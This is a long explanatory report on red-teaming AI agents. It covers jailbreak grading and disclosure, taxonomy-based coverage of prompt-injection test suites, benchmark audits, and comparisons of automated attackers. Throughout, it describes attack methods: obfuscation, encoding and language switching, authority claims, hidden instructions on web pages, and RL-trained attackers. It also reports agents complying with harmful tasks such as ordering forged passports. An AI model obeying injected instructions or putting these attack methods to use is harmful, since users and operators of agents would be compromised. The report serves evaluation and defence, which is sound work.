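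Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* on November 10 that the Frontier Model Forum has since proposed its own CVSS-style system, which grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria correspond closely to the first three of Anthropic's axes. A shared industry scale would reduce the risk of every developer inventing its own, which Resilient Cyber considers the worst outcome. But it wouldn't settle the question of independence, because the Forum's members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

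### Reporting a jailbreak

Developers can only rate and fix the jailbreaks they hear about, and outsiders often have trouble reporting them. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) identifies three problems: many developers have no official channel, most existing channels require broad non-disclosure agreements, and developers grade the reports themselves, often by unpublished rules. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers. Even with those contacts, he says, companies dispute the severity of findings and set their own timelines for fixing them.

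OpenAI and Anthropic have bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers have to be accepted and sign an agreement, and they can't publish without permission. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. It is unclear whether a researcher may warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability programmes they have. SpaceXAI directs reports to an email address. Barton-Cooper wrote to it in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google argues that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave respond that some methods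 can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples.

After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic opened a separate channel for cyber jailbreaks of that model. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic does not pay for submissions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between this channel and the weapons programme to outside pressure rather than to the severity of the risks.

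They support the CJS scale and want developers to publish similar rules for other kinds of harm, ideally with appeals to an independent expert. But CJS levels would be a poor basis for setting bounties. A jailbreak that a researcher reports in confidence scores 0 for discoverability, while the same jailbreak posted online gets the maximum score. This makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but a bounty tied to the level could pay researchers less for reporting in confidence.

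Companies already share some findings with each other. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*, the Forum's member firms signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, which can include jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the firms to publish how much they use the agreement. For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports, notify every affected developer at once, and let researchers publish after a limited time. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988, and in July 2026 a group of university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the center's process. It still depends on developers choosing to take part.

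## How is a test suite mapped onto a taxonomy?

Testers can sort the tests in their suite into a taxonomy's categories and look for empty ones to see which kinds of attack they haven't tried. Severity ratings don't show these gaps because they only describe attacks that somebody has already found.

Mapping tests onto a taxonomy predates the red-teaming of agents. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) used a grid with ten kinds of risk, such as fraud, on one side and ten attack styles, such as role play, on the other. Language models filled all 100 cells with prompts that worked against chat models. At each step, the software picks an existing prompt and a different cell, favoring cells whose current prompt is weak. One model rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell. A judge model then compares the chat model's answers to the new prompt and the cell's old one, and the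 software keeps the prompt that drew the more harmful answer.

About 92% of the prompts in the finished grid worked against two small Llama models. The search did worse when it wrote every prompt from scratch or only reworked prompts within their own cells, so an attack from one cell is evidently a useful starting point for another. *RainbowPlus* (2025), a successor, keeps several prompts in each cell instead of one.

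### Building the grid

Chat models receive most attacks directly from the user, so two axes may be enough. For an agent, testers also need to know how the attack arrived. The procedure goes roughly like this:

1. Choose the axes. Technique, delivery channel and attacker's goal are a natural choice, because they vary independently. He, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *ASPIRE*, use much the same three.
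2. Build the grid and cross out any cells that the threat model excludes. An attacker who can only edit web pages can't send calendar invitations.
3. Label each attack by what its text shows, and put it in the matching cell or cells.
4. Count the attacks in each cell.
5. Write new tests for the empty cells, or explain why they can stay empty.

Each axis of a taxonomy should measure a single property. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) uses a grid of four targets and six techniques, but one of the six, indirect injection, is a way of delivering text. A Base64 instruction on a web page could therefore go under either indirect injection or obfuscation.

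Labelling attacks by their text matters because a model told to write one kind of attack may write another. If testers ask for a persona and get a plain command, the attack doesn't belong in the persona cell. In AutoPI, Damianakis and Psounis label the successful attacks after the run, regardless of what the attacker intended. Samvelyan and colleagues fixed each prompt's cell in advance, partly because a classifier might put it in the wrong one. This avoids classifier errors, but the labels are correct only if the rewriting model followed its instructions.

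For the PIAtlas audit, Damianakis and Psounis replaced the attacker's request with a placeholder so that the labels would describe only how the attack was built. The labelling model had to decode any disguised text before checking for other techniques. It also had to quote the words that justified each label, so that a person could check the label without redoing the labelling.

### Six hundred attacks or thirty-six

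Suppose the testers of the email assistant use the six PIAtlas classes and three channels (web pages, emails and calendar invitations), which makes 18 cells. For simplicity, suppose each attack uses one class. A suite of 600 web-page attacks that all use instruction manipulation or structural spoofing tests 2 of the 18 cells. A suite of 36 attacks, two per cell, tests all of them.

The smaller suite is better for finding out which kinds of attack work at all, but two failed attacks in a cell are weak evidence that the cell is safe. If attacks of some kind succeed 20% of the time, two independent attempts will both fail 64% of the time, and the cell will look safe. The larger suite would almost certainly reveal a weakness of that size in either of the two cells it tests, but it leaves the other 16 untested.

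Extra axes leave more cells empty. With four attacker goals, the grid has 72 cells, and 36 single-class attacks can fill at most half of them. Testers usually can't make many attempts in every cell, so it makes sense to try each cell a few times and then use the remaining attempts where attacks nearly worked or the harm would be worst.

Real test suites can be as repetitive as the imaginary one. The PIAtlas data includes 2,000 attack templates from Agent Security Bench, but Damianakis and Psounis found that these are five wrappers, each repeated with 400 different tool names. When they merged 20 public datasets, 48.8% of the 868,374 records were exact duplicates.

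### What a failed attack tells the testers

Suppose two teams test the same email assistant on this grid of 18 cells:

| | Cells tried | Cells broken | Tested coverage | Successful coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 18 | 3 | 100% | 17% |
| Team B | 6 | 3 | 33% | 17% |

If the teams publish only the cells where their attacks succeeded, their results look identical, even though Team A failed in 15 other cells, while Team B failed in 3 of those and didn't test the remaining 12. For this reason, He and colleagues mark failed and untested cells separately on their map. They also don't treat a failed attack as proof of security.

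Team A's 15 attacks may have failed because the assistant resists them or because the team wrote them badly. The team can help distinguish the two by using the same method against a model known to be weak. If the method breaks the weak model in every class, as AutoPI did with Qwen3.6-35B, it can at least write working attacks of each kind, so its failures against a stronger model are better evidence of resistance. If it breaks neither model, the results are mostly evidence about the team's attacks rather than the assistant's resistance.

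Successful coverage also tends to rise with the number of successes. An attacker with 500 successful attacks will probably have hit more categories than one with 50, even if both vary their methods equally. Damianakis and Psounis therefore also compare attackers at equal numbers of successes.

Some automated attackers must meet a formal coverage requirement. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) require their search to find failures in a minimum share of six threat categories, and report finding failures in all six on the open model GPT-OSS-20B. This requirement stops the search from returning only variants of one attack, but the search couldn't meet it on a sufficiently robust model unless the testers lowered their standard for what counts as a failure.

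### The weakest class

Untested cells matter because an attacker needs only one technique that works. For each class of technique, let the survival rate be the share of scenarios in which the agent withstands the best attacks of that class. The agent's worst-class survival is the lowest of these rates. In AutoPI, Damianakis and Psounis write the consequence of testing only some classes as an inequality:

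minimum survival over the tested classes ≥ minimum survival over all classes

Suppose the email assistant resists obfuscation in 90% of scenarios, social engineering in 85% and structural spoofing in 40%. Testers who try only obfuscation and social engineering will report a worst case of 85%, when the true figure is 40%. Testing another class can only lower the reported minimum or leave it unchanged. An incomplete evaluation therefore overstates the agent's worst-case resistance unless it includes the class the agent resists least often.

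Even 40% may overstate the assistant's robustness, because a real attacker can use different classes in different scenarios. In this example, the three classes break 10%, 15% and 60% of scenarios. If structural spoofing breaks every scenario that the others break, the assistant resists such an attacker in 40% of scenarios. If the three sets of broken scenarios don't overlap, it resists in 15%.

The inequality also assumes that testers found the best attacks in each class they tried. Google's general attacker evidently failed to do this for turn injection against Gemini 3.8 Flash. A tick in a cell shows that someone tried that class of attack, and the number of attempts roughly indicates how hard they tried.

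### What public benchmarks leave out

Damianakis and Psounis used PIAtlas to check what the public benchmarks test. After removing duplicates, they had 444,498 attack instructions from 20 datasets. They labelled 8,663 of these: all 4,663 templates from 13 benchmarks and a random sample of 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, a public contest. They counted a class as covered if at least 5% of a source's templates used it.

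The table gives the percentage of templates that use each class. Rows can add up to more than 100% because most templates combine classes. InjecAgent and AgentDyn are benchmarks for agents that use tools, BrowseSafe is a collection of attacks on browser agents, and CyberSecEval is a broader security suite.

| Source | Templates | Instruction manipulation | Structural spoofing | Obfuscation | Social engineering | Scenario framing | Output coercion | Classes covered |
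|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Security Bench | 2,000 | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| InjecAgent | 105 | 100 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| AgentDojo | 36 | 100 | 94 | 8 | 89 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| AgentDyn | 11 | 100 | 82 | 9 | 64 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| BrowseSafe | 1,079 | 99 | 33 | 5 | 82 | 51 | 5 | 5 |
| CyberSecEval | 154 | 92 | 13 | 18 | 27 | 26 | 14 | 6 |
| All 13 benchmarks | 4,663 | 99 | 35 | 5 | 29 | 14 | 8 | 6 |
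| LLMail-Inject sample | 4,000 | 99 | 76 | 69 | 67 | 4 | 12 | 5 |

The first four rows are benchmarks that researchers commonly use to evaluate defences for agents. Each covers two to four of the six classes, and none includes a scenario-framing template. A defence that scores well on one of them has shown only that it can handle a few kinds of prompt injection.

Even four classes is a generous count for AgentDojo and AgentDyn, because their obfuscation totals four templates, all of which pass the instruction as tool arguments. The 5% threshold also requires more templates in larger benchmarks. One template is enough to cover a class in AgentDyn, while Agent Security Bench would need 100.

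The audit counts the templates a benchmark contains, but an evaluation may use only some of them. AgentDojo's stock attack combines instruction manipulation, structural spoofing and social engineering in one text. Running it in all 949 scenarios tests three classes, but always together and in nearly the same words.

### What attackers chose when they could adapt

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) shows what people try against live defences. Between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 participants made 461,640 attempts to hijack a simulated email assistant, using 208,095 different prompts. Participants wrote emails, and a simulated user then asked the assistant to summarise recent messages or answer a question about them. To succeed, an email had to reach the model, get past any detector and make the assistant send a specified message to a specified address.

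The organisers told participants which defences they faced. These included a text classifier, a model acting as judge, a detector that reads the model's internal activity, and spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it. Participants didn't see the assistant's replies, but they learned which steps of each attempt had worked. Failed attempts were not penalised. After the contest's main phase, the organisers strengthened the defences, blocked close copies of earlier attacks and ran a second phase.

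In the main phase, less than 1% of submissions succeeded from start to finish. There seems to have been a trade-off between evading the detectors and persuading the model. The assistant called the email tool in about 19% of the attempts that a detector caught, compared with 4% of those that no detector caught. This is another reason to record where an attack failed, since a blocked attack might work well on an agent without detectors.

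Damianakis and Psounis conclude that adaptive attackers favour the classes that benchmarks neglect. Obfuscation is the clearest case, making up 69% of the contest sample and 5% of the benchmark templates. Structural spoofing and social engineering were also more than twice as common in the contest as in the benchmarks overall. But both are even more common in AgentDojo than in the contest, so the finding doesn't apply equally to every benchmark. Scenario framing, which all four agent benchmarks lack, made up only 4% of the contest sample.

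The contest's setup also influenced which techniques people chose. Disguising text makes sense when a classifier is reading it, but attackers facing an unfiltered agent might not bother. All the participants had much the same goal of making the assistant send an email. Since most submissions failed, the percentages reflect what people tried more than what worked. The labelled sample comes only from the main phase and overrepresents attacks that triggered the email tool, because the available data included every submission marked as having done so.

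There is better evidence that the benchmarks were too easy. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, had an attack success rate below 5% on earlier benchmarks, including AgentDojo. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed contest attacks against it, the rate was 32%. GPT-5's rate was 22.8%, compared with at most 0.2% on earlier agent benchmarks. Both the tasks and the techniques differed, so the mix of classes may not explain the whole gap.

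Contest attacks can also help testers fill empty cells. Abdelnabi and colleagues had a model reword successful attacks to pursue new goals, and the new versions worked against GPT-4o in 28% of attempts to upload a file to the attacker and 45% of attempts to delete calendar events. They also had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks from a list of 12 families of technique drawn from the contest. Without any revision, 90 of the new attacks worked against GPT-5.4-mini and 10 against GPT-5.2. Rainbow Teaming had earlier found that attacks from one cell are useful starting points for another, and this seems to hold for agents too.

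### Labelling mistakes

Coverage is unusually sensitive to labelling mistakes, because one attack can be enough to fill a cell. If the labeller wrongly adds obfuscation to 1% of the attacks in the suite of 600 that use only two classes, about six attacks will appear in a cell that nobody tested. A larger suite gives the labeller more chances to make this mistake, so its coverage will tend to look better than it is.

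The PIAtlas labels contain errors of this kind. The first author also labelled 300 of the records, and judged about one in nine of the model's obfuscation labels in that sample to be wrong. Damianakis and Psounis used the sample to correct their percentages. In the contest data, obfuscation fell from 69% to 63% and social engineering from 67% to 59%, but the direction of every comparison between the contest and the benchmarks stayed the same. The large differences in the audit are therefore fairly reliable.

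Results near a threshold are less reliable. Across all 13 benchmarks, correction lowers the share of templates with obfuscation from 5.4% to 4.6%, with a 95% interval from 2.1% to 6.6%. The original share was just high enough for the class to count as covered, but the corrected share is too low.

Techniques also seem harder to label than goals. Iyer and colleagues had two people sort 115 attacks into their grid, and they chose the same cell 86.1% of the time. When a second language model relabelled 200 attacks, it agreed with the original labels on the attacker's target in 94.5% of cases but on the exact cell in 80.5%. Testers can reduce the effect of labelling errors by requiring several distinct attacks before they count a cell as tested, and by having a person read the attacks in any cell that contains only a few.

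### Counting cells or counting harm

Iyer and colleagues' audit shows how much a coverage figure depends on what testers count. They listed the attack methods in three benchmarks, matched them to a taxonomy drawn from 932 papers and looked up the cell for each. HarmBench, which tests jailbreaks of chat models, at least partly covers four cells. AgentDojo and InjecAgent cover the same two cells, hijacking tools and stealing data through indirect injection. Together the three benchmarks cover 6 of 24 cells, or 25%. If cells are weighted by the number of known attack types in them, coverage is about 80%, because the benchmarks cover the cells that researchers have studied most.

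Coverage figures from different taxonomies are also hard to compare. AgentDojo covers 2 of the 24 cells in this grid (8%) and 4 of the 6 PIAtlas classes (67%), although the benchmark is largely the same in both mappings.

Neither way of counting reflects harm. Iyer and colleagues found that no public benchmark they examined tests service disruption, such as tricking an agent into running up huge bills. One published attack made reasoning models use up to 46 times as many tokens. Service disruption makes up about 5% of the attack types in the taxonomy, so its absence barely affects the 80% figure. But the gap might matter a great deal to a company that pays for every token. The PIAtlas audit can't reveal this gap because PIAtlas leaves out the attacker's goal.

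A technique can also cause serious incidents even when a test suite covers it well. In one of the real incidents that Damianakis and Psounis classified, researchers took over an account through Perplexity's Comet browser using a plain instruction hidden behind a spoiler tag on Reddit. A grid that listed only techniques would have shown instruction manipulation as well tested, but adding delivery channels might have shown that nobody had tried hidden text on a web page.

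Testers can make the grid more informative by recording the worst outcome in each cell instead of a tick, perhaps on the L0 to L6 scale for agents' actions. The grid would then distinguish cases where the assistant sent a colleague a stray greeting from cases where it forwarded the whole mailbox to a stranger.

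## Does wider coverage find more weaknesses?

When testers use an attempt on an empty cell of the grid, they can't use it on an attack they already know works. Whether this is worthwhile depends partly on what counts as a weakness. Attackers that rely on a few techniques currently find more scenarios in which the agent fails, while wide searches find more distinct ways of making it fail.

The most direct evidence comes from the AutoPI experiment of November 2026, in which Damianakis and Psounis compared wide and narrow attackers on AgentDojo.

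### The attackers

Damianakis and Psounis ran AutoPI in two ways. The first, a sweep, tries AgentDojo's stock attack, then one attack for every sub-technique in the PIAtlas taxonomy, then rewritten versions of the attacks that failed. The second, a rewriting run, makes up to 600 attempts to rework the stock attack without using the taxonomy. They compared both with three attackers from other groups, all built to succeed as often as possible.

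PIMiner, from *Agent Against Agent* (2026), turns past attacks into a library of written strategies and reuses them on new targets. Here it built its library by attacking Qwen3.6-35B on AgentDojo, so it had prior exposure to both the model and the benchmark. *AutoDojo* (2026) doesn't need this preparation because it uses a language model to revise its attacks against each new target, but it doesn't support Workspace, AgentDojo's largest suite.

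The strongest of the three is CtH, which Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, trained by reinforcement learning. A small attacker model writes a batch of attacks on one scenario, and training then makes the kinds of attack that worked more likely. A batch teaches it nothing if all the attacks fail or all of them succeed. If each attack works with probability s, the chance that a batch of K attacks contains both outcomes is:

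1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K

If each attack independently has a 20% chance of success, a batch of eight has an 83% chance of including at least one success. If each has a 0.1% chance, that falls to less than 1%, so an untrained attacker learns almost nothing from a strong target.

Yin and colleagues solved this by training the attacker on weaker models first. It started with GPT-5 nano, then moved to GPT-5.6 Luna and finally GPT-5.6 Terra. Each time it moved on, it could already beat the next model occasionally. On the AgentDyn benchmark, the trained attacker succeeded against Terra in 45.0% of scenarios within ten attempts. The success rate was 1.6% when they left out Luna and zero when they trained against Terra from the start.

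### Making the budgets equal

Each PIMiner attempt uses about 24 times as much computing as an AutoPI attempt, because PIMiner's attacker generates thousands of words of reasoning each time. Damianakis and Psounis therefore gave the attackers equal amounts of computing instead of equal numbers of attempts. The sweep's models generated 147 million tokens (word fragments) over the whole benchmark. The same amount of computing allowed PIMiner 32 attempts per scenario and CtH 41, compared with up to 529 for the sweep.

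These budgets include training, but the calculation favors CtH. Damianakis and Psounis estimated that its training would take 78 GPU-hours on their hardware and spread this over all of its attempts on two benchmarks. The sweep's budget was 51 GPU-hours, so if they had counted all the training against this one run, CtH couldn't have made a single attempt. But a company that reuses a trained attacker on dozens of models would use even fewer GPU-hours per attempt than they assumed.

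| Attacker | Practised beforehand | Scenarios broken | Scenarios broken, without Workspace | Techniques that worked, of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, sweep | No | 42.9% | 73.6% | 31 |
| AutoPI, rewriting run | No | 68.2% | 86.9% | 20 |
| CtH | Yes | 84.1% | 96.9% | 21 |
| PIMiner | Yes | 57.3% | 81.7% | 22 |
| AutoDojo | No | – | 62.2% | 21 |

The target is Qwen3.6-35B. AutoDojo used about three times its share of computing, so its success rate is probably too high. The last column comes from longer runs that gave CtH and PIMiner 100 attempts per scenario, and so more chances to show variety.

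### More ways in, but few more scenarios

CtH broke nearly twice as many scenarios as the sweep, using ten fewer techniques. Its successful attacks are very alike, with more than 99% claiming some kind of authority and 95% arguing that the agent is obliged to comply. AutoDojo's successes also resemble one another, with five techniques each appearing in at least 76% of them. Scenario framing, the class that includes fiction and games, accounts for 16 of the sweep's successes, one each of CtH's and PIMiner's, and none of AutoDojo's.

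The sweep broke very few scenarios that the narrower rewriting run missed. AutoPI's two runs together broke 670 of the 949 scenarios, and the rewriting run alone broke about 647 of those, so the sweep added around 23. Its other successes, almost 400, were in scenarios that the rewriting run also broke.

The sweep's value therefore depends on how the developer intends to fix the problem. If the developer trained the email assistant to ignore claims of authority in web pages, CtH's success rate might collapse and the assistant would look much safer, even if it still obeyed instructions written in French or encoded in Base64. The sweep would reveal this weakness, since encoding and language switching are among six techniques that worked for it and for none of the rival attackers. But if the developer stopped the assistant from emailing strangers, the wording of the attack would no longer matter,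 and CtH's longer list of broken scenarios would be more useful.

Running several narrow attackers also gives variety. The three rivals together succeeded with 28 techniques, only three fewer than the sweep, and three of the 28 never worked for AutoPI. Running several attackers only for coverage would be inefficient, but a team that already runs more than one may gain less from a sweep than the table suggests.

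The sweep's low success rate may be due to the simplicity of its attacks rather than its breadth. Each attack is built on a single sub-technique, and the successful ones have a median length of 31 words, compared with 219 for CtH's. The rivals' attacks typically combine five or six sub-techniques. Combining techniques could well make attacks stronger, and a wide search could do it too. But AutoPI's 132 sub-techniques make 8,646 pairs, so a sweep of pairs would have to be selective. Damianakis and Psounis leave this for future work.

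The rewriting run also had a good starting point, because AgentDojo's stock attack was written for AgentDojo. On IPI Arena, the same text broke none of the 41 scenarios. With 529 attempts each, the rewriting run then broke 12 scenarios and the sweep broke 14. The difference is tiny, but it suggests that a narrow search loses its advantage when testers don't already have an attack that nearly works.

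### Does the taxonomy mark its own homework?

AutoPI uses PIAtlas to write its attacks, and Damianakis and Psounis also used PIAtlas to score how varied each attacker's attacks were. This could favour AutoPI even if its attacks were no more varied than the other attackers'.

They tried to prevent this in the labelling. Three separate calls to Claude Opus 5.5 labelled each successful attack from its text alone, without knowing which attacker had written it, and a label counted if at least two of the three agreed. Of the successes from the sweep's first attempts at each sub-technique, 73% got the label AutoPI had intended, so the labels don't merely repeat its instructions. But the labelling model worked from the same definitions as AutoPI's generator. Text written to fit a definition may be easier to recognise than text that uses the same trick by accident, and blind labelling can't remove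 this advantage.

When the attackers are compared at equal numbers of successes, the sweep's lead over PIMiner shrinks from nine techniques to two or three. In random samples of 98 successes, the sweep averaged 22.9 techniques, PIMiner 20.4 and CtH 16.5.

Damianakis and Psounis also measured variety without the taxonomy. They hid the attacker's goal in each text and used embedding models to calculate how far apart the texts were. The attacks from the sweep and PIMiner were about equally varied under one embedding model, but PIMiner's were more varied under another.

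A good explanation for the sweep's poor result here is that AutoPI always tries the stock attack first. That attack worked in 98 scenarios, so a large part of the sweep's collection is the same text with a different goal filled in. When Damianakis and Psounis removed those scenarios for every attacker, the sweep had the most varied attacks according to both embedding models. It also averaged 26.0 techniques in samples of 132, compared with 20.8 for PIMiner. I think these checks show that the sweep's extra variety is real, though the gap is smaller than 31 against 22.

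### Six successes against Claude Haiku 5.5

The results against a more robust model are much less informative. Of the 97 scenarios that Damianakis and Psounis used for Claude Haiku 5.5, the sweep broke six, CtH and PIMiner broke five each, and AutoDojo broke four of the 57 it could run. The AutoPI paper correctly describes the sweep's success rate as 20% to 50% higher than its rivals', but the difference is only one or two scenarios. The stock attack alone had broken four, so hundreds of further attempts per scenario added only two more.

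The same goes for coverage. The sweep succeeded with five of the six classes, CtH with four, PIMiner with two and AutoDojo with one. With so few successes, one attack that combines several techniques can change the ranking. The budgets were again unequal, with up to 529 attempts for AutoPI and 100 for CtH. A developer whose model is as robust as Haiku 5.5 can't yet tell from this experiment whether a wide search would find more.

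Damianakis and Psounis used the same open model, Qwen3.6-35B, to write AutoPI's attacks on both targets, and a more capable model might have done better against Haiku. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) found that all of their target models became much less resistant as the attacker became more capable. Their attacker, developed at Google DeepMind, is a group of agents working in teams. Each team starts with a different strategy from a database, but its agents can read other teams' notes and switch strategies if another looks better. The database grows as the agents find attacks that work. Assigning different strategies makes the attacks varied, while their strength comes from the model behind the agents. Testers may need both variety and strength for robust targets.

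### Breadth without depth

Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood Google's general attacker in 60% of scenarios but withstood an attacker limited to turn injection in only 36%. Damianakis and Psounis cite this in favour of wider coverage. However, the narrower attacker found the weakness, and a sweep that tried turn injection a few times and moved on might also have missed it. Making the attacker persist with one technique seems to have helped, but testers would need to do this for each technique in turn to find the one the model resists least. That would quickly add up to many attempts. AutoPI's sweep allows four attempts per sub-technique, whereas the Google comparison allowed 150 per scenario.

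### Many techniques, one harm

In the AutoPI experiment, the benchmark sets the attacker's goal. Finding 31 ways to get the assistant to send Alice the phishing link reveals a lot about how the assistant processes instructions, but it doesn't test whether the assistant would also delete her calendar.

ASPIRE, by He and colleagues, searches for new harms as well as new methods. It first lists the places where an outsider could plant text and the tools that could do damage. Two models then propose tests. The Explore model looks for harms and routes that nobody has confirmed, while the Exploit model repairs attacks that nearly worked and checks whether successful ones also work elsewhere. Every distinct combination of harm, injection method and location with at least one success counts as a vulnerability. He and colleagues ran each model alone and then both together, against an agent built on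 Gemini 3.7 Flash:

| Search | Tests that succeeded | Distinct vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

A team that looked only at the success rate would choose Exploit over Explore and find fewer than a third as many vulnerabilities. The comparison is a little unfair to Exploit because, when run alone, it could only work on candidates from the initial survey. The combined search may also have benefited from running more tests, because each model has its own quota. Still, a search that never proposes a new harm seems unlikely to close the large gap between 24 and 81.

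The 96 vulnerabilities aren't 96 separate faults. Two of them might involve the same harm and method in different places, and one fix could remove both. The set includes 43 harms but only six injection methods, so most of ASPIRE's variety is in details that a taxonomy of techniques doesn't record, such as the harm and where the text is planted. In one test, the agent registered an attacker's login key on GitHub, which would have given the attacker lasting access to private code. In another, the planted text was in the title of an empty Slack channel.

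ASPIRE also provides good evidence that using varied methods doesn't guarantee finding varied harms. It measured how evenly successful attacks were spread across categories of method and harm, from 0 (all in one category) to 1 (perfectly even). When Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote the attacks, the score was 0.78 for methods and 0.90 for harms. With the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the methods score was almost the same, at 0.77, but the harms score was only 0.59.

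The choice of measure can also change which defence looks best. Without a defence, ASPIRE's success rate on AgentDojo was 52.4%. PI-Guard, a filter that detects injections, lowered it to 42.0%. MELON, which reruns the agent with the user's task hidden to see whether it still makes the same tool calls, lowered it only to 51.0%. But across AgentDojo and AgentDyn, MELON removed 18 of the 96 vulnerabilities, while PI-Guard removed 12. With either defence, all six methods still worked in at least one case.

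### What a model learns from narrow attacks

Developers train their next models on the attacks that red teams find, so a narrow search could also harm those models. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a small open model, Qwen3-4B. The researchers took a training set of fixed attacks and added new ones from RL-Hammer, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. The new attacks clustered around two templates. After training, a family of attacks that the model hadn't seen succeeded 30.7% of the time, up from 25.7%.

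The narrow training helped overall but left the model worse off against one family, which people cite as evidence that narrow training backfires. Averaged over all the unseen fixed attacks, the success rate fell from 33.3% for the original model to 19.6% after training. The success rate of attacks from an adaptive search also fell, from 57.5% to 40.0%. This is worrying for a developer because the average would have hidden the family that got worse.

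He, Wang and colleagues then rewarded the attacker for variety. A language model describes the strategy behind each successful attack, and software condenses the descriptions into a small set of basic strategies. A new attack earns a bonus if the existing set explains it poorly. As training went on, the success rate of a held-out kind of attack against models trained on the latest attacks fell from 50% to 20%. Without the bonus, it rose from 20% to 25%. The direction is encouraging, but the run with the bonus started 30 points higher and finished only 5 points lower, so the bonus made little difference to the final strength of the defence.

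A larger collection of attacks isn't necessarily better for training. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports on an experiment by researchers from the same three universities as He, Wang and colleagues. They trained Qwen3-4B separately on the output of two attackers, PISmith, which had found 7,132 working attacks, and RL-Hammer, which had found 4,282. In the worst case among three unseen attacks, the model trained on PISmith's collection failed in 19 of 40 tasks, and the model trained on RL-Hammer's failed in 11.

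Eight tasks could be luck, but the larger collection also produced the weaker defence in two of the other three setups. The researchers partly attribute this to repetition. Both attackers have a check meant to ensure variety, but it compares wording, so RL-Hammer could pass it by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. The results show that the number of successful attacks is a poor guide to their value for training. They don't show that RL-Hammer's collection was better because it was more varied, since both collections stopped adding much that was new early on.

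A cleaner test would keep the training set the same size and change only its variety. Damianakis and Psounis cite a study of jailbreaks that did this and found that greater variety made models more robust to unseen attacks. Damianakis and Psounis haven't trained a model on AutoPI's own attacks, so nobody knows yet whether training on its 31 techniques would produce a better defence than training on CtH's 21.

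Anthropic's training against injections had covered tool results but not pasted text, a gap in delivery channels that a list of techniques wouldn't have revealed. A red team could have used all 34 techniques in PIAtlas, put every attack in a tool result, and reported full coverage, even though the model still followed the same instructions in a pasted email.

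## Which weaknesses appear only when a model acts as an agent?

A chatbot can also follow instructions in a pasted email, so that weakness isn't specific to agents. Researchers have tested what changes when a model gets tools by giving the same model similar harmful requests as a chatbot and as an agent. The early results were striking, but the chat and agent versions of a test usually differ in more than the tools.

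### One model, tested twice

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains 110 malicious tasks in 11 categories, such as fraud and harassment. Each task requires two to eight tools, often in a particular order. In one, the agent must find a seller of forged passports on the dark web and email an order. The tools are imitations with no effect outside the test.

The harm score gives partial credit for each step of the crime the agent completes. Simple rules check whether the agent called the right tools and wrote to the right address, and a language model judges only narrow points, such as whether the email asks for a passport. An agent that agrees to help but does the task badly therefore gets a low score.

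Each harmful task also has a harmless counterpart, such as reporting a lost passport to a consulate, to test whether a jailbreak makes the agent less competent. A jailbreak template written for chatbots, with small changes to mention tool calls, cut Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusals from 85.2% to 16.7%. The model then scored 81.9% on the harmful tasks it didn't refuse, compared with 82.0% on the harmless ones. Mistral Large 2 refused only 1.1% of the harmful requests even without a jailbreak.

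To compare agents with chat, Andriushchenko and colleagues rewrote some of the tasks to require only a text answer. The table shows how often four models refused.

| Model | As an agent | In chat | As an agent, with jailbreak | In chat, with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.0% | 72.7% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 81.8% | 88.6% | 90.9% | 72.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.4% | 93.2% | 68.2% | 100% |
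| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 95.5% | 29.5% | 72.7% |

Without a jailbreak, all four models refused more often in chat than as agents. Every figure in the table is a multiple of 1/44, which suggests a sample of 44 requests. If so, the gap for each Claude model is only three requests. The gaps are much larger with the jailbreak, except that Haiku refused more often as an agent.

The comparison held the model and the subject of the request constant, but changed the wording and the amount of work. *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2025) kept the two versions closer together. Its test suite, BrowserART, pairs each of 100 harmful requests for browser agents with a chat version that means nearly the same thing. The chat version might ask for an email that persuades someone to reveal their social security number. The browser version adds a recipient and has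 the agent write the email on an imitation of Gmail.

GPT-4o attempted 12% of the harmful requests as a chatbot and 74% as a browser agent. When people reworded the requests it had refused, the agent's total rose to 98%. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 changed least, and as agents they attempted only 11% and 10% of the original requests. These models are all from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

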